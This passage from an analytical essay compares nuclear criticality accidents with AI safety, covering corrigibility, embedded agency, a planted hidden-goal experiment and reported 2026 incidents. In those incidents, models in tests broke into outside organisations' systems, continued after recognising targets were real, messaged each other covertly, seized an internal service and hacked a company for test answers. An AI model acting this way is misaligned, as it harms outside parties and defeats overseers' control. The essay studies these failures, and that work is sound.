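| Los Alamos, May 1946 | yes | yes | steady hand | none (a slip) |
| Mayak, March 1953 | no | no, log was wrong | mass limit | wrong picture |
| Mayak, April 1957 | no | no, hidden crust | batch limit and cleaning | wrong picture |
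| Mayak, January 1958 | in part | yes | draining into narrow bottles | missing knowledge |
| Oak Ridge, June 1958 | yes | no, leak into an "empty" vessel | valve and level check | wrong picture |
| Vinča, October 1958 | yes | no, counters had reached their limit | neutron counters | wrong picture |
| Los Alamos, December 1958 | yes | no, plutonium in solvent | separate filtering of solids | wrong picture |
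| Idaho, October 1959 | yes | no, solution siphoned away | raised loop in the pipe | wrong picture |
| Mayak, December 1960 | yes | no, false log entry | mass limit | knowing breach |
| Idaho, January 1961 | yes | no, air trapped in a line | narrow pipe | wrong picture |
| Seversk, July 1961 | yes | no, uranium in pump oil | cold traps for uranium | wrong picture |
| Hanford, April 1962 | yes | unclear | orders about a valve | unclear |
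| Mayak, September 1962 | yes | no, scrap unusually rich | mass limit | wrong picture |
| Seversk, January 1963 | yes | no, tenfold error | mass limit | wrong picture |
| Seversk, December 1963 | yes | no, unnoticed solvent | level gauges | wrong picture |
| Wood River Junction, July 1964 | yes | no, wrong bottle | label and analysis | wrong picture |
| Electrostal, November 1965 | yes | no, oxide in a vacuum system | filters and water samples | wrong picture |
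| Mayak, December 1965 | yes | no, result for another batch | mass limit | wrong picture |
| Chelyabinsk-70, April 1968 | yes | in part | rule for unmeasured systems | missing data |
| Mayak, December 1968 | yes | in part | ban on wide vessels and on re-entry | knowing breach |
| Windscale, August 1970 | yes | no, trapped solvent | mass and concentration limits | wrong picture |
| Kurchatov Institute, February 1971 | yes | yes | calculation before the test | missing data |
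| Kurchatov Institute, May 1971 | yes | no, fuel rods shifted | base plate | wrong picture |
| Idaho, October 1978 | yes | no, diluted chemical | alarms and sampling | wrong picture |
| Seversk, December 1978 | yes | no, ingots mixed up | one-ingot limit | wrong picture |
| Buenos Aires, September 1983 | yes | probably | draining the tank first | knowing breach |
| Novosibirsk, May 1997 | yes | no, crust and bulging walls | thin tank | wrong picture |
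| Sarov, June 1997 | yes | no, wrong dimension | calculation and second person | wrong picture |
| Tokaimura, September 1999 | no | yes | batch limit and narrow columns | missing knowledge |

In 20 of the 30 accidents, 17 of them in plants, the main problem was that the people involved had a wrong picture of the situation. In three others they knowingly broke the rules, in two they lacked knowledge, and in two they lacked data. The Daghlian and Slotin accidents fit none of these categories, because each man knew the physics and what was on the table. The Hanford accident is unclassified because the witnesses' testimony doesn't fully agree with the technical findings.

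In 17 plant accidents, staff misunderstood the situation. In eight, uranium or plutonium had collected somewhere unnoticed. In six, someone relied on a wrong record, label, result or assumption about what a container held. In the other three, solution flowed somewhere that staff thought it couldn't reach.

Some of this sorting is open to dispute. McLaughlin and colleagues found several causes behind every plant accident, and in at least 14 of the 22 somebody didn't follow a written rule or an order. Nine of those 14 are classed here as wrong pictures. Reclassifying all nine as knowing breaches would leave eight wrong pictures and eleven knowing breaches in the plants. But nothing suggests that anyone involved in those nine thought they were close to criticality, although investigators seldom recorded what operators were thinking. At Los Alamos in 1958, Wood River Junction, Electrostal and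 Idaho in 1978, staff had the wrong picture because they had skipped a required step, such as taking a sample, that was meant to show what a vessel held.

Missing data was the main problem only in experiments. Experimenters build arrangements that nobody has measured, so misjudging the effect of a piece of plastic or a new reflector can take them past criticality. Plants aim to stay well below criticality, so they can tolerate uncertain figures. Even Mayak's early limits, which were based on calculation alone, were below the critical amounts.

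### The safe operations that nobody counted

These accidents occurred among thousands of safe operations. At Novosibirsk, nearly 4,000 transfers to the tanks may have gone well before the one that ended in a chain reaction. Many of them added uranium to the deposit, so the safe transfers shouldn't be counted as successful tests of the tanks. The same was true of the batches that passed safely through the trap at Windscale.

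Selection also makes it hard to know how dangerous rule-breaking is. A breach in 14 of 22 accidents sounds damning, but the comparison depends on how often people broke rules on days when nothing happened. If they did so in 5 per cent of ordinary operations, a breach multiplied the risk by

(14/8) / (5/95) ≈ 33

If they did so in half of all operations, the same calculation gives 1.75. McLaughlin and colleagues give no figure for how often breaches occurred on days without accidents. The years of bucket use at Tokaimura and the infractions at Y-12 suggest that such breaches are common.

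Accident reports also don't record when theory helps prevent an accident, as when an engineer calculates that a proposed tank could go critical and orders a narrower one. So the finding that none of the 22 plant accidents came from an analyst's faulty calculation doesn't show how many accidents good calculations prevented. The finding also comes from criticality specialists judging their own profession, although the reconstructions support it.

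McLaughlin and colleagues call the human element the dominant cause of every plant accident, which is true but explains little, because people also designed and ran the plants that had none. Some countries handled fissile material without any process accident, and comparing their plants closely with those that had accidents would be more informative.

### Why accidents became rare

Plants had 17 accidents in the 14 years from 1957 to 1970 and four in the next 29, so the yearly rate fell almost ninefold. If the rate had been constant from 1957 to 1999, the probability of 17 or more of the 21 accidents happening in the first 14 years would be less than one in 100,000. Choosing 1970 as the dividing line after seeing the dates exaggerates the contrast, but not enough to make chance a plausible explanation.

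McLaughlin and colleagues put the rate since the mid-1960s at about one accident every ten years. That is too low for the world, which had six accidents from 1966 to 1999, or one every five or six years. It fits the Soviet and Russian plants, which had three in that time.

Favourable geometry has the best evidence behind it. Seversk had three accidents with liquids from 1961 to 1963, but none between replacing its wide vessels and 1999. Soviet plants had 11 accidents up to 1968, by which time few wide vessels remained, and two in the following 31 years. Theory contributed directly, because designers used calculation and measurement to work out how narrow a pipe had to be. A pipe of the right width then protected operators who knew nothing about neutrons. But designers could have used much of this knowledge earlier.

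Geometry can't fully explain the decline, because accidents in experiments fell just as steeply, with 34 up to 1970 and four afterwards. A critical assembly is meant to go critical, so its shape can't be chosen to prevent that. Laboratories were probably doing fewer such experiments, and remote control protected people but didn't prevent bursts. If less activity reduced accidents in laboratories, it may have done so in plants too.

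McLaughlin and colleagues give some support to this idea by associating the wave of accidents around 1960 with a very large increase in production without a matching increase in management's attention to criticality. The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964, the year of its last process accident until 1978. But the Soviet Union kept producing weapons material into the late 1980s, and its accidents also became rare, so lower output explains the American decline better than the Soviet one. Without figures for how much material the plants handled, nobody can calculate how far the risk per tonne fell.

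The first compilations of critical masses appeared in the late 1950s, just as accidents became frequent, so publishing the data did not stop them at once. The first national standards followed in the mid-1960s, as accidents declined. Specialists who worked only on criticality safety were hired in the same period, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Specialists had to turn the published data into limits for particular vessels, and managers had to pay for the new equipment.

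The first edition of the accident review appeared in 1967, too late to have caused the American decline. Individual reports had circulated earlier and probably helped some plants. Publication may have sped up learning in the West, but Soviet accidents also became rare by the end of the 1960s, while the authorities were still keeping them secret. This suggests that plants could improve without publication.

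Alarms can't explain a fall in the number of accidents, since they sound only after a chain reaction has started. They did prevent deaths, most clearly at Oak Ridge in 1958, but they came too late for eight of the nine people who died in plants, who were beside the vessel at the first burst. The ninth went back in after the alarm had sounded. At the Idaho plant in 1959, local alarms had gone off so often that staff had learned to wait for a second or third one before leaving. When the accident happened, they crowded through the usual exit instead of the marked evacuation route. The shielding had protected them from the burst, but one person received 50 rem (0.5 sievert) from airborne fission products on the way out. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that shielded plants should reconsider whether to evacuate as other plants do.

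The reduction in accidents was probably due mostly to narrow vessels and full-time specialists, with lower output also contributing in the United States. The evidence is stronger for the vessels, because their effect is visible at a single site within a few years.

### Three explanations from sociology

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents whatever their operators do, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. The Windscale accident fits the first condition well, because a trap meant to control contamination also held back the solvent. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least four plant accidents to obscure process conditions and unplanned chemistry.

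Tight coupling fits less well. A chain reaction past prompt critical is extremely tightly coupled, but the events that led to one were often slow. Solvent collected at Windscale for months, and crust grew at Novosibirsk for more than ten years. One sample or one look inside could have broken the sequence at almost any time. Other accidents were barely complex, such as those caused by putting a fourth ingot in a container or a seventh batch in a tank. The decline in accidents also counts against reading the theory to mean that accidents are inevitable, although Perrow's own argument allows that simpler systems will have fewer, and a narrow pipe is simpler to run safely than a wide tank with a mass limit.

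The phrase "normalisation of deviance" comes from Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan studied how NASA engineers came to accept damage to the seals of the space shuttle's boosters because the shuttles kept returning safely. The use of buckets at Tokaimura is the closest parallel. At Wood River Junction, two operators each washed 10 to 12 bottles in the wrong tank in the eight days before the accident. The idea also fits the Idaho plant in 1978, where supervisors knew that staff generally ignored procedures.

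But people can only get into the habit of ignoring warnings or rules that exist, and the review records no breach in eight of the 22 plant accidents. At Windscale, nobody knew about the layer of solvent, so they couldn't have grown used to it. The Mayak engineer who altered the log in 1960 doesn't fit either, since he hid the excess instead of treating it as normal. Accepted departures from the rules are also easy to find after an accident, and they may have been just as common in plants that never had one.

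Research on high-reliability organisations began in the 1980s with a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They asked why aircraft carriers and air traffic control had so few accidents. Their answers included constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small failures, and a willingness to let the most expert person decide, regardless of rank. The last of these was missing in the 1968 Mayak accident, when a shift supervisor evaded a radiation specialist who had forbidden him to go further.

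Skilled and disciplined staff are a less reliable defence than this research might suggest. Seversk relied on those qualities in 1978, when it left its ingot containers big enough to hold a critical mass. The men at Chelyabinsk-70 were specialists, and their confidence contributed to their deaths. Overlapping checks fail together when they depend on the same wrong number, as the work orders and the expected result did at Seversk in 1963. The Berkeley group also chose organisations for their good records, so its evidence has the opposite bias to a list of accidents. Choosing by record would not separate careful organisations from careless ones that were lucky or, in the case of plants, protected by favourable geometry.

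## What a theory of AI agency would be, and who thinks safety depends on one

Perrow, Vaughan and the Berkeley group studied organisations whose engineers largely understood their machines. An engineer at a plutonium plant could calculate k for any vessel described to them. Nobody can yet predict in the same way what goals an advanced AI system will pursue and when those goals will become dangerous.

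### Systems that developers train

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. Developers choose the network's general layout, the training data and a way of scoring its outputs. A training algorithm then gradually changes the numbers to improve the scores. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every capacity. MIRI's *The Problem* quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compares this process with "designing the principle of evolution".

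MIRI uses "goal" to mean only an outcome that a system keeps steering events towards, whatever goes on inside the system. In this sense, the chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning. Developers can score a network only on the cases they give it, and networks with different goals can score equally well on those cases but behave differently elsewhere. Choosing the right goal (outer alignment) is therefore a separate problem from getting a trained system to have it (inner alignment).

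MIRI illustrates the inner problem with human taste. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and this gave people a liking for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similar stand-ins for the intended goal. The analogy shows that this can happen but not how often, and MIRI concedes that training is much less random than natural selection. It also cites a January 2024 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on secret instructions that it then kept hidden during evaluations. The experiment shows that tests can miss a hidden goal, but not that ordinary training produces one, because the researchers planted the instructions.

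Interpretability research tries to find out what a network's numbers do. In June 2024 Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we don't understand how neural networks work", and Neel Nanda, who led interpretability work at Google DeepMind, agreed. MIRI chose these remarks to support its case, and they are more than two years old. But both researchers had a professional interest in claiming more progress.

### Prediction, design and measurement

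A theory of AI agency might let developers predict when a system will become dangerous, for example how capable it has to be before it starts to resist correction. It might instead let them design a kind of system whose safety follows from how it is built. Or it might let them examine a finished system and find out which goals it has.

Each of these has limited use alone. A developer with a proven design still has to check that the trained network matches it. A developer who can measure a network's goals still needs a prediction to know which results would be reason to stop the project. Most theoretical work so far is about prediction and design for idealised agents, while interpretability and behavioural tests are attempts at measurement.

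### An agent inside the world it reasons about

The best-known model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and the model places the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game.

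A real AI system is part of the world it acts on. It is too small to hold a full model of that world, and it may be able to change its own program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four open problems for such an agent: how to choose between actions, model a world larger than itself, create a more intelligent successor that keeps its goals, and stop its own parts from working against it.

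Their five-and-ten problem shows how choice itself can break down. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is money. To compare the two, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But an agent that can inspect its own program may already know which bill it will take. If it is certain not to take action A, then the probability of any result B given A is

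P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0

which is undefined.

An agent that uses logic instead of probability can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The argument then has four steps:

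1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. P is then true. The agent took the five and got 5, and the half about the ten is also true, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 says that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself: □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that".

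So P has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five. More time to think doesn't help, because the long search leads it to the proof. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they tilted the example by making the ten the default. In a more even version, the choice depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs.

The example shows that the usual definition of a good choice, the action with the best consequences, stops making sense for an agent that can predict itself. A theory that predicts how such agents behave would need a better definition. The example doesn't imply any particular failure in today's trained networks, because they don't choose by searching for proofs.

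### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

Ordinary probability theory also assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. No real reasoner does, since even a computer may need years to finish a long calculation. Researchers who study logical uncertainty ask what a reasoner should believe about the answer in the meantime.

This work has produced a definite result. *Logical Induction* (2016), another MIRI paper, gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and keeps improving these probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the algorithm's probability for a statement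 is 50 per cent, it will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trader who risks a limited sum, using a strategy that is reasonably fast to compute, can make unlimited profits from it.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many useful properties from this one condition. A logical inductor learns to predict patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check them, and it forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox. But the condition rules out only unlimited profits, not large finite ones, so it doesn't limit how wrong the probabilities can be on a given day. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical uncertainty as an open problem.

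### Accepting correction and shutdown

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve them once it is off. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, and colleagues set out the problem in 2015. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), they wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't prevent or cause the press, makes sure any agents it creates are corrigible too, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

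These conditions are hard to combine. An agent that expects a score of 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone shuts it down gains 10 points by blocking the shutdown button. If its designers add a reward of 12 for shutdown, it gains 2 points by getting someone to press the button. If they set the reward at exactly 10, the agent has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to build one into a successor. The designers would have to adjust the reward whenever the score the agent expected from its task changed.

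*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, argues that an agent has a reason to accept being switched off if it is trying to achieve what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The person's decision to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this requires an agent that already pursues the person's goals, and building one is an unsolved problem. Its own method is meant to make an agent accept shutdown and changes to its goal, whatever that goal is.

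*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. No gain on a later goal can make up for a loss on an earlier one. The paper proves that this order holds even if the agent has learned the goals with some error. These results apply to an agent that pursues the five goals at least approximately, so developers would still need a method for training such an agent and a measurement to confirm that it pursues them.

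Researchers still disagree about how to state the shutdown problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. It also allows the right behaviour to vary with circumstances. Among the newest work, *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses measurement and aims to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test. Such a test can catch an agent that resists shutdown, but passing shows only how the agent behaves in the situations tested.

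### Guarantees with numbers attached

Some researchers want safety guarantees like those in other engineering fields. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it does.

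For a drug pump, the specification might be that the dose never exceeds a limit, and the model would cover the patient and the pump. If the model omits a way for the valve to stick open, the proof remains correct but the patient may still get an overdose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore proposes that the model include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can occur. That may be practical for a pump, but it is much harder for a general AI system that deals with millions of people, because the model would have to cover how they respond.

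*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares the hoped-for guarantees with the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It says that formal verification gives complete certainty "given specified assumptions", but that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, goes further in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), writing that proving AI safe is "not a kind of thing that math can do in principle". The two statements are compatible, since it is possible to prove things about a model without being able to prove that the model matches the world. But they show that people who value theory disagree about how much to expect from it.

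### Whether theory has to come first

Yudkowsky and Soares have argued for years that researchers need to understand agency before anyone builds a powerful system. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015) compares work on logical uncertainty to inventing calculus before aiming a rocket at the Moon, and argues that without the right concepts, engineers can't even state what a safe course would be. Yudkowsky later turned the comparison into a dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), set in a world that has rockets but no calculus or Newtonian physics.

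In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky responds to an obvious objection to the comparison, that engineers could launch some rockets and learn from the misses. He accepts that experiments on weaker systems teach something, but argues that the first system able to kill everyone will differ from all of them, and that nobody will get a second try. He writes that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

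In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Enrico Fermi's first reactor as an example of understanding that came in time. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book, says that people are "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi modelled the reactor.

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer expect the theory to arrive soon. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) recounts that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity", saying that humanity would not solve the problem. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes a shift from research papers to policy work and the book. So in practice, "theory first" now means not building superintelligence.

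Other researchers think steady engineering may be enough. Paul Christiano, who has worked on alignment theory and on alignment at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that researchers would "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to notice and respond.

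AI systems might also do much of the research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to the book, imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers running at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 researcher-years of work every year. It tells pessimists that such systems "might think of something that you haven't". The plan depends on developers being able to tell that the copies are trustworthy, and they lack a way to measure that. The reply argues that each generation would have to align only a slightly more capable one, so the first step would be much like the problem people already face.

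*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that theorists and experimenters both draw their evidence from a world without superintelligence and have to hope that it carries over. Theory made slow progress and fell out of fashion, while the large AI companies settled on experiments with their strongest models. The post recommends small increases in capability, long pauses between them, and theories, tested on past models, that predict what a model will do when it gains a new ability. A record of successful predictions would be better evidence than either group has now.

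The disagreement is about how much lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and nobody has measured this. Experience with current systems supports Christiano's claim that experiments teach a lot, but by itself it can't show that they teach enough. Yudkowsky's historical examples show that careful people sometimes fail on the first attempt, but not how likely failure is with AI. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, adds that they still sound as if they expect a sudden leap in ability and AI whose values fit a single mathematical function. If trained systems don't work that way, some of MIRI's theory may describe the wrong kind of agent.

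### What Yudkowsky asks for besides theory

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that theory alone would be enough. He came closest in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". But that textbook contains ideas "that actually work robustly in practice", so it draws on a century of testing as well as theory.

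In the 2026 essay he says it is a misrepresentation that he wanted to get everything right from pure theory, and writes, "I have never said anything like this." One of his examples is Mars Observer, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA knew all the relevant physics. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

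Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a document from November 2017, listed what a project to build human-level AI would need. Besides an "alignment mindset", meaning a deep understanding of how AI systems think and how they could go wrong, he asked for:

- trustworthy people in command, who wouldn't object if the technical leaders were ready to erase the disks
- the ability to keep dangerous research secret
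- security good enough to stop major governments from quietly stealing the code
- a commitment to the common good
- a lead of about two years over competitors

He asked for such strict secrecy and security because he expected that, for at least a year, anyone who obtained the code could remove its safeguards and cause a catastrophe. Even after that, he wrote, safe operation would need "a continuing major effort at supervision". He also wanted the project to write down the assumptions behind its safety case and keep checking whether they were still true.

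Of the six requirements, only the alignment mindset is mainly about understanding, but Yudkowsky called its difficulty "the real killer". In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he also attributed his pessimism more to technical difficulties than to failures of coordination. He thinks understanding is necessary and the hardest requirement to meet, but that a project with it could still fail through theft, haste or bad leadership.

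In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen doubts that even a complete solution to alignment would make people safe. He argues that the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give its users, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. He adds that much alignment work, though well meant, brings those capabilities closer. A theory of AI agency would not remove this danger, because it could predict how a system will respond to its owner's orders, but not which orders the owner will give.

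## Would a correct theory of AI agency be enough?

Suppose an AI system's owner never gives it a harmful order, and researchers have a correct theory of AI agency. They can predict when a system would become dangerous, design one that won't, and examine a finished network to find its goals. The project could still go wrong. Criticality accidents are useful evidence about how, because they happened at plants and laboratories that had a correct theory of nuclear physics to draw on.

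### The argument in five steps

1. The theory of chain reactions was correct throughout the period of the 60 known accidents.
2. The accidents happened because the people involved lacked something the theory could not supply, such as accurate data, training, a true picture of what a vessel held, or the discipline to follow a rule.
3. A developer with a correct theory of AI agency would need to get the same things from somewhere else.
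4. Developers will sometimes lack one of them, as nuclear plants did.
5. So a correct theory of AI agency would not be enough to make advanced AI safe.

Step 1 holds if "theory" means only the theory of chain reactions. Physicists can use it to calculate k for any arrangement that someone describes, but it doesn't cover how solvent collects plutonium or how a crust grows in a tank. If "theory" meant a full account of everything in the plant, the argument would fail at step 1, because no plant has ever had one.

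The evidence for step 2 is the causes of the accidents. The main one was a wrong picture of the situation, and most of the other accidents came from missing data, missing knowledge or knowing breaches. But nobody has counted the accidents that theory prevented, so although the record shows that theory was insufficient, we can't conclude from it that theory contributed little.

The conclusion is modest, and few people would dispute it. Even Yudkowsky, who thinks understanding is the hardest requirement, also asked for trustworthy leaders and tight security. It is harder to say how much danger a correct theory would leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a theory the first very powerful system has a 50 per cent chance of having disastrous goals, and that a project whose system has good goals still has a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous operating error. The total risk is

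0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

With these numbers, a correct theory would remove the first term, which is most of the risk, but still leave a one in ten chance of catastrophe. We can't get the real numbers for AI from the criticality accidents.

### The four gaps in an AI company

Steps 3 and 4 depend on whether an AI company would have the same gaps between theory and safe operation.

A theory of agency would need measurements of each network, just as a calculation of k needs the size and contents of a vessel, so missing data would be a problem. AI also has no agreed counterpart to k. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits in late 2026 on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures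 how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. By contrast, two laboratories that calculated k for the same vessel would get almost the same number.

If only specialists understood a correct theory of agency, other people's ignorance of it would still be a problem. Data on critical masses had been public for decades before the Tokaimura accident, yet the operators there probably didn't know that their tank could go critical. A theory of agency would probably be harder to learn than the rule that wide tanks are dangerous, and the engineers who set up a test or connect a model to a company's files would rarely be theorists.

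People might also understand a danger and go ahead anyway, especially near a deadline. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the incidents of summer 2026, that tests of new models lacked proper monitoring. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees were anonymous, but the newspaper had seen the messages. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously, according to DT Next, which carried the story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The case resembles the push for output at Mayak more than the engineer's false log entry there, since nobody is said to have broken a rule.

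The most common gap in the nuclear record, a wrong picture of the situation, also appeared in the 2026 incidents.

### What went wrong in the 2026 tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. No theory of agency existed, so the incidents can't show how a project that had one would fare. They are evidence only about how well leading companies ran tests under their own rules.

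Anthropic described its cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It was testing how well its Claude models could break into computers, using exercises with invented targets. The instructions told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that provided the test environment. In six runs, models looking for their target reached real systems, and they got into three organisations in total. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

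A correct theory would not have exposed this error. A theorist might have predicted that a model told to attack a simulated company would attack whatever it found, but everyone would have considered that harmless because they thought the model could find only fictional machines. In Idaho in 1978, the analysts' drawings showed an alarm that nobody had installed. Similarly, the instructions in Anthropic's tests described the network as closed when it was not. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

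Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later it blamed operational security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The later explanation fits the evidence better, because in all four of its runs Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real but carried on. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, in test sessions that its first review had missed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

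In August, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to a test. The case developed over two months, and OpenAI's staff had several warnings.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
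|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving one another messages in a shared internal service, and some had reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the messages |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
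| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, which had taken place on 11–13 July | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert about the internal service | Staff connected their agents with the break-in, told Hugging Face and stopped the test |

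Staff at Seversk in 1961 had also restarted a process too soon after an alarm. OpenAI's staff did better in one respect, because they found a real cause on 5 July and fixed it. But unlike uranium, AI agents can look for ways around a fix, and these agents found another way out within days.

The tests also encouraged the agents to improvise. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The awkward drain valve at Tokaimura had encouraged workers to improvise in much the same way. Anthropic's new rules require outside testers to check whether tasks are impossible.

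This account of the missed warnings depends on OpenAI's own report. OpenAI also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the messages. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited both groups to the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the May and June warnings.

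### Could a design be safe by construction?

A supporter of theory can object that the argument assumes people must apply the theory correctly every day. With favourable geometry, engineers apply it once, when they design the vessel. Similarly, if a theory of agency showed developers how to build a kind of system that stays safe whatever its operators believe, they would need far fewer rules. The nuclear record supports this objection, most clearly at Seversk after the plant replaced its wide vessels.

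The thin tanks at Novosibirsk also had favourable geometry, yet they went critical after their walls bulged and a crust built up inside. Further training, a new tool or a connection to another company's software might similarly take an AI system outside the conditions assumed in a designer's proof. OpenAI wrote of its security controls that establishing guarantees once is not enough, because several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap.

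Inspectors also have no simple way to check that an AI system matches its design. They can measure the walls of a tank, but nobody can yet measure a network's goals that directly. Unsafe systems could exist alongside safe ones, as the wide tank at Wood River Junction stood within reach of the narrow bottles. Even if one company built its systems to a provably safe design, another could train an ordinary network because it was cheaper or more capable.

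The objection is therefore partly right. A safe design would reduce the dependence on people more than anything else a theory might offer, as narrow vessels probably did in the plants. Developers would still have to inspect the systems built to that design and keep unsafe systems away from them.

### A material that can respond to its safeguards

An AI system may be able to form beliefs about its safeguards and act on those beliefs, whereas plutonium has the same critical mass whether or not anyone is watching. This difference affects the comparison in several ways.

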